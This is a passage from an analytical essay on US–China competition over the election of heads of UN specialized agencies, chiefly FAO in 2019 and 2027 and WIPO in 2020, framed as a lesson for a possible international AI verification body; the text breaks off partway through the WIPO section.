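# United States–China contests over the heads of UN specialized agencies, and what they suggest about an AI verification body

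## How UN specialized agencies choose their heads, and why the two powers compete for the posts

The United Nations system includes fifteen specialized agencies, which set standards, collect statistics and run programmes in fields such as food, aviation, telecommunications and labour. Member governments usually elect each agency's head, who is called the director-general or secretary-general depending on the agency. The United States and China competed over the votes at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in 2019, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) in 2020 and, less directly, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 2022.

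The United States and China now also compete over artificial intelligence. Some proposals for governing AI involve a verification body, an international organization that checks whether states keep an agreement, for example by inspections. No such body exists for AI, but if governments create one, they will have to agree on who runs it. The agency elections show how the two countries behave when such a post opens.

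### What an agency is and what its head controls

Article 57 of the UN Charter defines specialized agencies as organizations that governments establish by agreement, that have wide international responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health or related fields, and that are linked to the United Nations by a second agreement. The UN's Economic and Social Council negotiates the second agreement and the General Assembly approves it. The Council may then consult the agencies and make recommendations to them, but each agency keeps its own treaty, members and budget.

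This separates the agencies from bodies such as the children's fund UNICEF or the World Food Programme, and from the departments of the UN Secretariat. In 2019 China nominated a former Hong Kong police chief to lead the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, but Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an Egyptian instead, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. The Secretary-General cannot do this at a specialized agency, where the member states choose the head.

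The powers of an agency head are easiest to see at FAO, whose Basic Texts collect its constitution and internal rules in one volume (FAO 2017). The Director-General has "full power and authority to direct the work of the Organization", under the general supervision of the Conference, in which every member sits, and a Council of 49 elected members. The Director-General appoints, promotes and disciplines staff with "unfettered judgement" and no duty to accept advice. The head also drafts the programme of work and budget, and can later move money within a budget chapter without asking permission. He or she convenes the Conference and the Council, attends all their meetings without a vote, puts proposals before them, and can set up expert panels. The Director-General also publishes an annual world survey of food and agriculture and acts for FAO in all its dealings with outsiders.

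The head's powers are limited. The Conference decides policy, and needs a two-thirds majority of votes cast to fix the level of the budget, admit a member, approve the text of a treaty or amend the constitution. The head cannot open a regional office without the Conference's approval, and needs the Council's consent to appoint or dismiss a deputy director-general. Senior appointments that a head makes in the last six months in office lapse within five months of the end of the term unless the successor extends them, a rule that looks like a guard against patronage. A head can therefore shape who works at the agency and what the members consider, but can do rather little that a determined majority of members opposes.

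Other agency heads have less authority. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications specialist writing on the internet-industry site CircleID, described the ITU as a federation of four largely autonomous bodies. The secretary-general runs only one of them, the General Secretariat, and answers to the members' conference and council. Rutkowski still thought the post significant because its holder coordinates the four bodies and can deploy resources.

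### Three ways of choosing

FAO elects its head by a whole-membership vote, in which each member state has one equal vote. Governments have three months to nominate candidates, who then address the Council and answer questions. The Council may not draw any conclusion from these sessions, so it cannot narrow the field before the Conference votes. A candidate needs a majority of the votes cast. If nobody gets one, the Conference holds two ballots among all the candidates and drops whoever came last in the second. It then drops the last-placed candidate after each ballot until three remain. It holds two more ballots among those three, drops the last-placed candidate, and keeps voting on the final two until one has a majority. When several candidates run, a government's second choice can matter as much as its first.

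Larger contributions bring no extra votes, but a member can lose its vote over unpaid dues. An FAO member loses its vote in the Conference if its arrears equal or exceed its contributions for the two preceding years, unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the country's control. Anyone counting votes therefore has some reason to track poor countries' unpaid dues. Dawn reported 182 ballots when FAO last filled the post, in 2023. The ITU's whole membership also elects its head, at a Plenipotentiary Conference, and 164 countries voted there in 2022.

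At WIPO, a committee of member states nominates one candidate for the full membership to confirm. According to WIPO's *Election of the Director General in 2020*, each government may propose one of its own nationals, and the Coordination Committee then votes by secret ballot until it has a single nominee. If the General Assembly refuses to appoint that person, the committee must nominate someone else, and the process repeats until the two bodies agree. The nominee also needs the required majority in the assemblies of the Paris and Berne Unions, the groups of states party to the older treaties on industrial property and on copyright. Because the full membership can only accept or reject the committee's nominee, a campaign has to win the committee first.

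In a third group of agencies, a council chooses the head. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) appoints its secretary-general. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the Council decides and the Assembly approves. Xinhua's *IMO Council backs second term for Secretary-General Dominguez* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Council renewed Arsenio Dominguez's mandate and recommended that the Assembly approve a term running to the end of 2031. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), the Governing Body chooses the head, and employers' and workers' organizations vote alongside governments, so a government that wants the post has to persuade voters who do not take instructions from any foreign ministry.

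| Agency | Who chooses the head | Term |
|---|---|---|
| FAO | All member states, one vote each, by a majority of votes cast | Four years, renewable once |
| ITU | All member states, at the Plenipotentiary Conference | Four years; the head elected in 2014 won a second term |
| WIPO | Coordination Committee nominates, General Assembly appoints | Six years |
| ICAO | Council | Three years; the head appointed in 2015 received a second term |
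| IMO | Council, with the Assembly's approval | Four years; the Council has backed a second for the present head |
| ILO | Governing Body of governments, employers and workers | Five years; the present head has won a second |

### Who held the posts in 2019

Chinese nationals led three specialized agencies before the FAO vote in June 2019, which gave them a fourth. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, describes their careers in *PRC Representation in International Organizations* (2020), its register of Chinese nationals in senior international posts. Zhao Houlin at the ITU and Liu Fang at ICAO rose within their agencies. Zhao ran the ITU's standardization bureau from 1999 to 2006 and was deputy head for eight years before the members elected him in 2014; they re-elected him in 2018. Liu spent two decades at China's civil aviation authority and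 eight years as ICAO's director of administration before becoming secretary-general in 2015. The other two came straight from government. Li Yong was a vice minister of finance until he took over the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2013, and Qu Dongyu was a vice minister of agriculture until he won the FAO post.

The United States had no vote at UNIDO because the Clinton administration had withdrawn from the agency in the 1990s. That made its top post easier for China to win than the others, at least as far as US opposition was concerned.

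Many commentators blamed the first Trump administration's retreat from the UN for the run of Chinese successes. Brett Schaefer, then an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, disputed this in *How the U.S. Should Address Rising Chinese Influence at the United Nations* (2019). He pointed out that Chinese nationals had also led four agencies in 2015 and 2016, before Donald Trump took office, because Margaret Chan then headed the World Health Organization (WHO). Whatever drew Chinese candidates to these posts therefore began well before 2017.

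Fox News reported that Americans led none of the fifteen specialized agencies in 2019, while Schaefer counted one, the World Bank. Schaefer's count fits better with the usual list of fifteen, which includes the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Americans also led UNICEF and the World Food Programme, both larger than many specialized agencies. Below the top posts, however, Americans far outnumbered Chinese. By Schaefer's count, the UN listed 23 Americans and three Chinese among its 202 most senior officials.

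By the spring of 2026 China's position at the top had shrunk. USCC's *People’s Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2026) lists one Chinese head of a specialized agency, Qu at FAO, and no Chinese nationals in the ITU's General Secretariat, which an American now runs. Chinese officials held posts one or two levels below the top, as a deputy at UNIDO, a deputy director-general at WIPO, an assistant director-general at the ILO, a director at the IMO and a senior manager at the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The ILO and IMO posts are gains, since the 2020 edition listed no Chinese nationals in either agency's senior management.

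### What each government says it wants

The United States stated its motive most plainly in the FAO race, when it circulated a non-paper, an unsigned diplomatic note, to FAO members before the vote. Devex, a news outlet that covers development aid, obtained a copy. "Our primary objective is to beat the Chinese candidate", the United States wrote, because Chinese leaders at Interpol, the ITU and ICAO had shown a bias towards Chinese foreign policy and a lack of transparency and accountability. It gave reasons to oppose the Chinese candidate but did not argue that an American, or anyone else in particular, would run FAO better.

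Article 100 of the UN Charter, which every government has accepted on paper, forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. FAO's constitution contains the same rule. Schaefer's evidence that China ignores the rule comes largely from a 2019 interview with Wu Hongbo, who had run the Secretariat's economic and social department. Wu acknowledged the rule but said that as a Chinese national he had to defend "the motherland's interests", and he described having UN security remove a "Xinjiang separatist" from a seminar. The admission is striking, but it comes from one man, who headed a department and not an agency.

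In 2018 China arrested Meng Hongwei, Interpol's Chinese president, and accused him of refusing to follow party decisions, among other things. Schaefer cites the arrest as an example of how China acts when an official fails to advance its interests. If that interpretation is right, Meng did less than Beijing wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the non-paper's claim of bias at Interpol.

Chinese officials say their country wants a fair share. In a September 2026 interview with Bloomberg, published in Mint as *China Pushes to Fill Trump’s Void Across Range of UN Activities*, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, said that China does not claim to be more powerful in the UN and that "we see ourselves as equals". The Foreign Ministry added that China "never manipulates UN affairs for its own selfish interests". Xinhua's *Chinese state councilor attends International Labour Conference* (2026)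 reports that the state councillor Shen Yiqin, addressing the ILO's annual conference in June 2026, expressed general support for the organization's founding mission and presented President Xi Jinping's global initiatives. None of these statements explains why Beijing wants its nationals to lead particular agencies.

Beijing complains that it has too few UN jobs, both for what it pays and compared with the United States and Europe. The complaint has merit on staff numbers, as even Schaefer granted in 2019. China's share of the UN's regular budget had risen from under 1 percent in 2000 to 12 percent, while its nationals made up about 1 percent of UN system staff in 2017, against 5 percent for Americans. Bloomberg put the number of Chinese staff at 1,641 in 2026, a third more than before the pandemic. The complaint was hard to sustain for agency heads in 2019, when China held four of the fifteen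 posts and no other country held more than two.

Both governments also have a more practical motive, because the agencies write technical standards that companies follow and publish findings that can embarrass a state. A 2026 ILO report called on China to end discriminatory practices against Uyghurs and pointed to evidence of coercive labour transfers in Xinjiang and Tibet. Artificial intelligence has made the ITU post in particular more important. Chinese officials have argued at the ITU that it should be the forum for global AI regulation, and Washington does not want the ITU to decide the matter or China to lead the debate.

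### American withdrawals and American ambitions

In 2019 Schaefer advised concentrating on the agencies that matter to American interests and spending nothing on the rest. Trump's second administration has tried something close to that. In February 2025 the president ordered a review of American membership in every international organization. That year the United States also announced that it would leave two specialized agencies, the WHO and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and it cut off support for the UN Human Rights Council and the agency for Palestinian refugees.

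On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more bodies. According to Space War's *Trump's withdrawal list masks US pullback from climate, security and development bodies* (2026), 31 were UN entities, and many were small advisory panels. The better-known ones included the UN's population fund, its trade and development conference and the climate change convention, none of which is a specialized agency. The White House said the bodies put "globalist agendas" ahead of American priorities or did their work badly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted in The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Withdraws From 66 UN Organizations, Including ReCAAP and UNCTAD* (2026), said the United States wanted "cooperation where it serves our people".

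The same officials planned to stay and compete in other bodies. According to *U.S. will exit dozens of international organizations* (2026), an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, they wanted to spend taxpayers' money on expanding American influence in standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, such as the ITU, the IMO and the ILO. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, has defended staying in the UN on similar grounds. In the summer of 2026 he said "I don't want to see UN Beijing", arguing that somebody else would invent a replacement if the United States left.

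Patrick and Zaritsky (2026), in *The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing*, argue that this picking and choosing is pulling the organization apart. It also does narrower harm in the contest over posts, as at the International Labour Organization (ILO), one of the three agencies on Washington's own list. As the ILO's largest contributor, with 22 percent of the budget, the United States traditionally holds the deputy post. In 2025 it asked the director-general, Gilbert Houngbo of Togo, to replace the incumbent, a former Biden adviser, with its new nominee, who gave up after months of delay. In April 2026 the ILO appointed another American, Sheng Li of the Labor Department, although Washington then owed it 257 million Swiss francs, about $328 million (Le Poidevin and Shalal 2026, *International Labour Organization appoints US official as deputy head after months‑long delay*, Reuters).

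Statement's *ILO Freezes US Official's Appointment Over Unpaid Dues* (2026) reports that by the start of June the ILO had rescinded Li's appointment and said that Li could not take up the post until the United States paid what it owed. Diplomats told Reuters that the ILO wanted at least $50 million.

Schaefer (2026), in *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO*, blames the review. It missed its August 2025 deadline, and the January list left out the ILO and many other large organizations, so they still did not know whether the United States would remain a member or pay. His complaint carries some weight because he has long been critical of the UN. In November 2026 the Governing Body gave Houngbo a second term, which runs until September 2032, according to Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026). Houngbo, who decides who gets the deputy's post, will therefore be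 in office well after Trump's term ends.

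## The FAO election of 2019 and the allegation about Cameroon's debt

In 2019 José Graziano da Silva of Brazil was finishing his second and last term as head of the FAO, and the State Department had already decided to fight China for the post. In mid-January Kevin Moley, the assistant secretary responsible for international organizations, told a gathering of American diplomats to do everything they could to thwart Beijing's ambitions. He described the FAO vote, then five months away, as an early test. *Outfoxed and Outgunned* (Lynch and Gramer, 2019) opens its account of the American defeat with this meeting.

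China's interest in FAO was partly domestic. A swine fever epidemic was killing its livestock, and the trade war with the United States was forcing it to buy cereals and soya elsewhere. China wrote in its letter of nomination that these crises had pushed food to the top of its priorities, according to *Qu Dongyu becomes first Chinese to head UN food agency FAO* (2019), an Agence France-Presse report in the Oman Observer.

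### From five candidates to three

Governments could nominate candidates from 1 December 2018 to 28 February 2019, as FAO's *Appointment of the Director-General* (2019) sets out. On 4 March FAO (2019) announced five names:

- Médi Moungui of Cameroon
- Qu Dongyu of China
- Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle of France, a former head of the European Food Safety Authority
- Davit Kirvalidze of Georgia, a former agriculture minister
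- Ramesh Chand of India

Moungui withdrew on 21 March. The other four candidates answered members' questions in April, and the United States asked Qu how he would make decisions independently of the Chinese government. "I am not a typical Chinese official, you know that, yeah?" he replied, describing himself as a scientist. He had a doctorate from Wageningen in the Netherlands and had been vice president of the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences for eight years. He also promised to resign as vice minister if he won.

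India withdrew Chand on 13 June, ten days before the vote and after months of campaigning. An FAO official told Devex that the decision seemed to have come from the prime minister rather than the campaign. Devex called the withdrawal a mystery, and its reporting contains no allegation that China gave India anything in return.

Cameroon, China and India all belonged to the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that coordinates positions across the UN system. Once Moungui and Chand had withdrawn, Qu was the only candidate from the group. *G77 & China Plenary members reached a consensus to support Dr Qu* (Lin, 2019) reports that the group's Rome chapter endorsed him on 17 June, four days after India's letter. Choosing among three of its own members would have been awkward for the group, so the withdrawals probably made the endorsement possible.

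### Why the opposition had two candidates

The European Union backed the French candidate, Geslain-Lanéelle. The FAO official told Devex that France and the EU sent a large team to Rome to lobby for her. She wanted to cut waste, protect natural resources and fill half of FAO's management posts with women, and she supported genetically modified crops and gene editing. Those last two positions were close to Washington's, since the United States has traditionally favoured market-driven farming and higher production.

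Washington's preference for Kirvalidze is harder to explain, because the American non-paper made no case for him. Kip Tom, the US ambassador to FAO, published some criteria in the week of the vote, and *Race to lead FAO nears the finishing line* (Chadwick, 2019) quotes them. Tom wanted a strong administrator who would work with the private sector, stay neutral between members and not use the post to further his or her own government's interests. Kirvalidze fitted the private-sector criterion well. He promised an annual investment summit with leading companies and venture capitalists, and he wanted FAO to help farmers sell online. But Geslain-Lanéelle could have met the same criteria, so they do not explain the choice.

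The United States tried to make up for the split by urging members, in the non-paper, to vote for the Georgian or the French candidate, "whomever is best placed to succeed in any given round of voting". The advice made sense under FAO's rules, as long as Qu did not win on the first ballot.

The American effort was also late. Tom had taken up his post only weeks before the election, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why does new Chinese head of UN food agency feed US suspicion?*, and the non-paper went out at the last minute. Moley had given his order in January, months before the State Department had an ambassador in Rome to carry it out.

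European governments may not have been united either. In a commentary, Institut Montaigne (2020), a French think tank, cited the FAO race as a case in which the EU had not acted as one and had done worse as a result. The ballot was secret, so nobody can check this. The EU had 28 members at the time, so even if they had all voted together, they would have supplied less than a third of the votes a winner needed.

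### The count

On 23 June 2019 Qu won on the first ballot with 108 of 191 votes. Geslain-Lanéelle received 71 and Kirvalidze 12.

Qu won 108 of the 191 votes, 12 more than he needed for a majority, and his two rivals together won 83. If the United States and the European Union had agreed on one candidate who kept all 83 votes, that candidate would still have lost. To win, he or she would have needed 13 of Qu's voters to change sides, for a result of 96 to 95. Winning by persuading Qu's supporters to abstain would have been much harder, since it would have taken 26 of them.

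The two candidates' combined votes were not enough to win, so by simple addition the split did not decide the election. A joint candidate with more time and a single American and European campaign might have won over the 13 more governments needed.

If Moungui and Chand had stayed in the race and taken 13 votes from Qu between them, he would have had 95 and the Conference would have had to vote again. Cameroon and India could plausibly have drawn that many from Africa and Asia. Qu would still have been far ahead, however, and would have needed only one more vote on a later ballot. The withdrawals most likely spared him a longer and less predictable election, but it is much less clear that they changed the winner.

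The Group of 77's endorsement did not bind its members. The group had over 130 members, so at least twenty did not vote for Qu, even if all his votes came from within it.

People on the losing side disagreed about how hard China had campaigned. An American source told the South China Morning Post that no candidate in FAO's history had won so many votes on a first ballot, "especially as they did so little to campaign". A European diplomat complained to AFP of "an aggressive campaign". They may have been describing different things, since Qu made few public appearances while Chinese diplomats lobbied governments directly. Reuters' *UN food body elects first Chinese head as climate crisis worsens* quoted Robyn Alders, an adviser at the British think tank Chatham House, who called the clear first-round majority an impressive achievement. AFP reported that many analysts had expected Qu to win.

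The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN argued in *The world deserves a Chinese FAO director-general* (2019) that Chinese leadership of UN agencies followed naturally from the country's growing share of the world economy and its larger contributions to the UN. Contributions can hardly explain the vote, though, because the United States was FAO's largest funder, giving nearly $290 million in 2018 on top of its regular dues, and its preferred candidate came last.

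### The debt that China cancelled

The best-known allegation about the election is that China cancelled part of Cameroon's debt so that Cameroon would withdraw Moungui's candidacy. The allegation's origin is unclear. The South China Morning Post repeated it in July 2019 and attributed it to unnamed critics, who spoke of a "coincidence". It cited no document or witness to a bargain.

The cancellation itself is well documented. In January 2019 Yang Jiechi, a senior Chinese diplomat acting as President Xi Jinping's special representative, visited President Paul Biya in Yaoundé. When CNN (2019) asked afterwards what had been agreed, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying replied that China had waived the interest-free debt between the two governments that Cameroon had not repaid by the end of 2018. The waived debt came to $78.4 million.

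The cancelled sum was a small part of what Cameroon owed. CNN, citing the International Monetary Fund (IMF), put Cameroon's total debt at about $10 billion and China's share at about a third, which would make the cancelled sum 2.4 percent of the debt to China. Cameroon's debt agency put the debt to China higher, at almost $5.7 billion, which would make the cancelled sum 1.4 percent.

CNN described the deal as nearly secret. China issued no press release, Cameroon's account of the visit left out the cancellation, and Hua made a statement only after a Chinese news report had wrongly put the sum at $5.2 billion. But Africanews' *China forgives Cameroon $78m out of $5.7bn total debt* (2019) gave roughly the right amount on 23 January, within days of the meeting, and attributed it to China. The figure was therefore public two months before Moungui withdrew.

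Neither government connected the cancellation to FAO. Cameroon did not answer CNN's questions, which came before the withdrawal and did not concern it. FAO's *تعيين المدير العام* (2019), the Arabic text of a note to members on the appointment, reproduces Moungui's short letter to FAO. He wrote that he was withdrawing because of circumstances and personal considerations that arose from concern for Cameroon's higher interests, both bilateral and multilateral. He mentioned neither China nor debt, but "bilateral" suggests that relations with another country had weighed on the decision. China is an obvious possibility, and so is France, which had its own candidate and had once ruled most of Cameroon.

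### Whether the cancellation was unusual

The dates partly support the allegation, but less than the usual account implies. The cancellation came about nine weeks before the withdrawal, while nominations were still open. Moungui was still on FAO's list of 4 March, so if the cancellation was payment for his withdrawal, Cameroon either nominated him after the debt was cancelled or kept him in the race for weeks afterwards.

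Cameroon had also asked for debt relief before FAO opened nominations in December 2018. Biya pleaded for it that September at a summit of Chinese and African leaders in Beijing, according to BusinessGhana's *China waives a year's worth of Cameroon debt*. At the same summit, Xi promised to cancel interest-free government loans falling due by the end of 2018 for several groups of African countries, including the heavily indebted poor ones. Cameroon belonged to that group, and Hua's description of what China had waived closely matches the terms of the promise.

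China had cancelled Cameroonian debt before the 2019 election, first in November 2001, according to *Chinese Government cancels $34 million of the Government of Cameroon's outstanding obligations*, an entry in AidData's research database of Chinese development finance. CNN puts a 2010 cancellation at $30 million, but AidData's *Chinese Government cancels RMB 30 million of Government of Cameroon's outstanding debt* puts it at 30 million yuan, a much smaller sum. Business in Cameroon's *Donations, cancelations, and deferment* (2021) reported that China cancelled more interest-free loans in 2020, a year after the election.

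| Year | Amount cancelled | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $34 million | The World Bank and the IMF put the present value at $20.4 million |
| 2007 | $32 million | Debts up to the end of 2005, in a wider round for heavily indebted African countries |
| 2010 | $30 million (CNN) or 30 million yuan, about $4 million (AidData) | Agreement signed at a China–Africa forum in Egypt |
| 2019 | $78.4 million | Interest-free debt unpaid at the end of 2018 |
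| 2020 | 10 billion CFA francs, about $17 million | More interest-free loans |

The closest precedent is the cancellation of 2007, when China was forgiving overdue interest-free loans across Africa. AidData notes that such loans usually run for 20 years. Kevin Acker, Deborah Brautigam and Yufan Huang found in *Debt Relief with Chinese Characteristics* (2020) that China cancelled at least $3.4 billion of African debt between 2000 and 2019, nearly all of it in interest-free loans. China rarely cancelled its much larger commercial and concessional loans.

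The size of the 2019 cancellation gives the allegation some support. It was more than twice as large as any earlier one for Cameroon and, if AidData's figure for 2010 is right, larger than the first three combined. The most likely reason is that more loans had fallen due, because the table shows no Chinese cancellation for Cameroon for more than eight years before it. But if China had wanted to offer Cameroon something, it would also have chosen a sum large enough to matter to Cameroon.

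Analysts who discussed the cancellation in early 2019, before anyone could connect it with FAO, suggested other motives. Chris Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Calgary, pointed to Cameroon's position on the Gulf of Guinea, where a Chinese company was building a deep-water port at Kribi. The first two stages of the port cost $1.2 billion, many times the value of the cancelled loans.

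### Whether aid buys votes

Economists have found evidence that aid influences governments in international bodies, but they have mostly studied the United States. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), by Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele, compared American aid with the votes of 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and concluded that aid did buy votes, chiefly when given as budget support or untied grants. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59 percent when that country took one of the Council's rotating seats. The increase was larger in years when important matters came before the Council.

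These results make it plausible that a large power would use an inducement in an FAO race, but they cannot show that China did so in 2019. They also come from bodies where everyone can see how a government voted or whether it holds a seat. FAO ballots are secret, so a government could accept an inducement and then vote as it liked, and researchers cannot run the same test on the result.

Unlike a vote, a candidate's withdrawal is public, so a government that pays for one can see whether it got what it paid for. This makes Cameroon's withdrawal more practical to buy than its vote, which is the best reason to take the allegation seriously.

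China would probably have cancelled the debt even if Cameroon had never nominated anyone. The request and Xi's promise both came before nominations opened, and China habitually forgives loans of this kind. Chinese diplomats could still have used the cancellation as an inducement by reminding Cameroon of the recent favour when they asked it to withdraw its candidate. This would have cost China less than cancelling debt it otherwise expected to collect. No official from either country has publicly described such a conversation, so the link between the cancellation and the withdrawal is inferred from their dates.

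### Reports of pressure on other governments

Other allegations concerned votes, and most rested on unnamed sources. The United States referred in the non-paper to "instances of pressure" without naming a country. The scientific journal Nature wrote in an editorial before the vote that China was "reported to be unabashedly leveraging" its Belt and Road investments to win support. Issues in Science and Technology, an American policy magazine, later published the claim that China had successfully lobbied countries that had received its investment. A government that had benefited from Chinese money might well have supported Qu without any threat, and these accounts do not distinguish gratitude from pressure.

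According to Inf'OGM's *Le chinois Qu Dongyu élu directeur de la FAO* (2019), which cites AFP, the European diplomat who complained of an aggressive campaign also reported a rumour that some members' debts, or their arrears to FAO, had miraculously disappeared just before the vote. Neither FAO nor the Chinese delegation denied this or commented on it.

FAO's published figures allow a partial check on the arrears. The Conference's official report (FAO, 2019) lists ten members that had lost their votes at the start of the session because of arrears, among them Iran, Venezuela, Somalia and Chad. The Conference restored the rights of all ten. FAO had 194 member nations and 191 votes were cast, so at least seven of the ten must have voted. A poor country did not need a benefactor to pay its arrears, because it could ask the Conference to restore its vote.

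These debts would have been cheap to pay, though. Liberia owed about $8,200 and €5,700, and Papua New Guinea about $10,800 and €37,800, and the Conference let both pay in four annual instalments. The report would not show a payment that another government made before the session, so the figures cannot disprove the rumour, but debts this small do make the motive weaker.

Accounts differ on which side the outgoing head, Graziano da Silva, favoured. The South China Morning Post wrote that he openly preferred Qu, and cited a report in Italian Insider, a Rome website, that China had promised to let him stay on as an adviser. Devex's FAO source said that the French side had a strong impression that he favoured China, while China complained that he seemed to favour France.

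### The secrecy of the ballot

Before the vote, some governments feared that delegates would photograph their ballots. A photograph would let a delegate prove to another government how they had voted, which would remove the protection that secrecy gives against bribes and threats.

Just before the vote, and after consulting the Council's chairperson, Graziano da Silva banned recording devices from the voting area. Delegates had to leave telephones, cameras and smartwatches in a basket at the entrance and show the tellers that they were carrying none. FAO's *Procedimientos de votación de conformidad con el párrafo 10 del artículo XII* (2019), a paper for its legal committee, describes the arrangement.

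One delegate is known to have broken the secrecy of the ballot, by showing a completed ballot paper to the whole plenary during the vote. The Conference recorded this as a violation of its rules but accepted the result as valid. The official report does not identify the delegate, the country or the candidate. The delegate may have been proving loyalty to another government or simply making a point in public. The ban on telephones could not prevent this kind of disclosure.

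The more serious charge appeared in 2022, when The Diplomat's *Trouble at the UN* reported, citing diplomatic sources, that China had pressed developing countries for evidence of how they had voted. The claim is plausible but unproven. In the article, no government confirms it on the record and no delegate describes being asked. Delegates who obeyed the ban would also have had trouble producing photographs.

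A later dispute over the voting rules lends it some weight. Western members asked for a review of the rules, and The Diplomat reports that China and like-minded states resisted stricter ones and argued that a state had a sovereign right to photograph its ballot paper. A government could hold that view on principle. But the main practical use of a photographed ballot is to prove to someone else how the state voted, and a government that had never wanted such proof would have had little reason to defend the practice.

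The review took almost four years. The chairperson of the Council held thirteen informal consultations between February 2020 and February 2023, according to FAO's *Introduction to Item 21* (2023). The consultations produced a voluntary code, which the Council sent to the Conference for adoption in July 2023.

The members ended up with softer wording on recording devices than they had started with. In 2019 nobody could take a recording device into the voting area, and the legal committee's paper proposed guidance that kept the ban. FAO's *Draft Voluntary Code of Conduct for Voting procedures under Rule XII* (2023) says that voters "should best leave" their devices outside. The draft, which is not legally binding, asks delegates not to display completed ballots and to avoid behaviour that could be seen as an attempt to influence the vote, but it does not specifically mention aid, debt relief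 or other inducements. If the 2019 allegations were true, the code would do little to prevent a repetition.

### The elections of 2023 and 2027

Qu won a second term unopposed in July 2023. He received 168 of 182 votes, according to *The United Nations and China's Rise*, a commentary from the German aid organization Welthungerhilfe. That was 60 more than in 2019. Western governments had quarrelled with him during his first term, but none nominated a rival. The Diplomat had observed a year earlier that they were reluctant to escalate the dispute, and an incumbent backed by the Group of 77 would have been difficult to beat anyway.

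He cannot stand again, so the post will be open in 2027. Three EU governments have put forward different candidates, as The Irish Times' *Phil Hogan's UN job race* reported in September 2026. Ireland has nominated Phil Hogan, a former EU trade commissioner; Spain its agriculture minister, Luis Planas; and Italy Maurizio Martina, one of Qu's deputies. A plan for the EU's 27 governments to vote on a joint candidate petered out earlier in the year. Ireland had pushed for that vote, but it has held the EU Council's rotating presidency since July and, as the supposedly neutral chair, will not press for it.

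European officials fear that the division will keep them from winning a post that no European has held since 1975. Each camp thinks it is the stronger. Hogan's supporters count on the centre-right governments within the EU, while Spain expects votes from South America and argues that the candidate must be able to win at FAO, not just in Brussels. Because FAO holds repeated ballots, European governments could unite behind whichever of the three survived, unless someone else won on the first ballot, as Qu did.

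In the summer of 2026, the African Union's Executive Council endorsed Josefa Sacko of Angola by consensus after Morocco and Uganda withdrew their candidates, allAfrica reports. Sacko was the Union's commissioner for agriculture from 2017 to 2025 and is now Angola's ambassador in Rome. If all 54 African states voted for her, she would have more than half the votes needed for a majority. The 2019 result is a reason for caution, since a large group's endorsement did not bring every member's vote.

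Turkey has nominated Mehmet Mehdi Eker, a former agriculture minister. He began campaigning at the FAO Council in June and had met representatives of about 40 countries, according to Daily Sabah.

None of these five candidates is American or Chinese, and other governments could still enter the race when The Irish Times reported on it. Neither that report nor the coverage of Sacko and Eker mentions a preference in Washington or Beijing. Martina's service under Qu might make him acceptable to China, but that is a guess. The Irish Times puts the vote in late June 2027 and allAfrica puts it in July, so the United States and China have time to choose a candidate from a third country. Washington instructed its diplomats five months before the 2019 vote and still had little in place when the campaign ended.

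## The WIPO race of 2020 and the American campaign against the Chinese candidate

Eight months after Qu Dongyu's victory at FAO, governments chose a new head for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the agency in Geneva that runs the international system for filing patents. China nominated Wang Binying, one of WIPO's deputy directors general. If she had won, Chinese nationals would have led five of the fifteen specialized agencies. The United States, which had lost at FAO, appointed a special envoy, campaigned openly against her and backed Daren Tang, the head of Singapore's intellectual property office.

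### What WIPO does and what it holds

A patent protects an invention only in the country or region that grants it. The Patent Cooperation Treaty, which WIPO administers, lets an inventor file one international application that counts as a filing in each of the treaty's more than 150 member countries. National offices still decide whether to grant the patent.

Most applicants file for a patent at home first. They then have twelve months to file internationally, usually through their own country's patent office, which sends a copy to WIPO. WIPO publishes the application 18 months after the first filing, so it usually holds an application for about six months before the public can read it.

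Applicants pay fees for this service, which makes WIPO unusually rich for a UN agency. It expected revenue of 880 million Swiss francs for 2020 and 2021 together, mostly from patent filings, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail. A government therefore cannot do WIPO much harm by withholding its dues, and a government that falls behind can still vote on the head. A rumour like the one at FAO, that somebody had paid off poor members' arrears before the vote, would have made little sense at WIPO.

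China is now the system's largest user. Of the 275,900 international applications filed in 2025, 73,718 came from China, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore’s Daren Tang gets second term at UN’s patent agency* (2026). The Chinese company Huawei has filed more than any other since 2017.

Intellectual property was also central to the trade war. The United States accused China of stealing American technology. The two governments signed a first trade deal in January 2020, seven weeks before the WIPO vote, and its opening chapter covered intellectual property. To Washington, electing the Chinese candidate would have put a national of the country it accused of theft in charge of the agency that promotes the protection of inventions.

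### From ten candidates to two

François Rivasseau, the French ambassador who chaired WIPO's Coordination Committee, invited nominations in September 2019. Ten governments proposed candidates by the deadline of 30 December. Four withdrew theirs between 22 January and 14 February, and Kazakhstan withdrew its own on 4 March, the day of the vote, leaving five candidates on the first ballot.

Tang led the first ballot with 37 votes and Wang came second with 19, according to IPWatchdog (2020), a trade publication for patent lawyers. Ivo Gagliuffi of Peru came last, and the committee eliminated him under its rules. WIPO's *Projet de rapport* (2020), the French draft of the minutes, names the four candidates who went through but gives no first-round vote counts. The committee had 83 members, so if nobody abstained or spoiled a ballot, the candidates from Ghana, Colombia and Peru shared the other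 27 votes.

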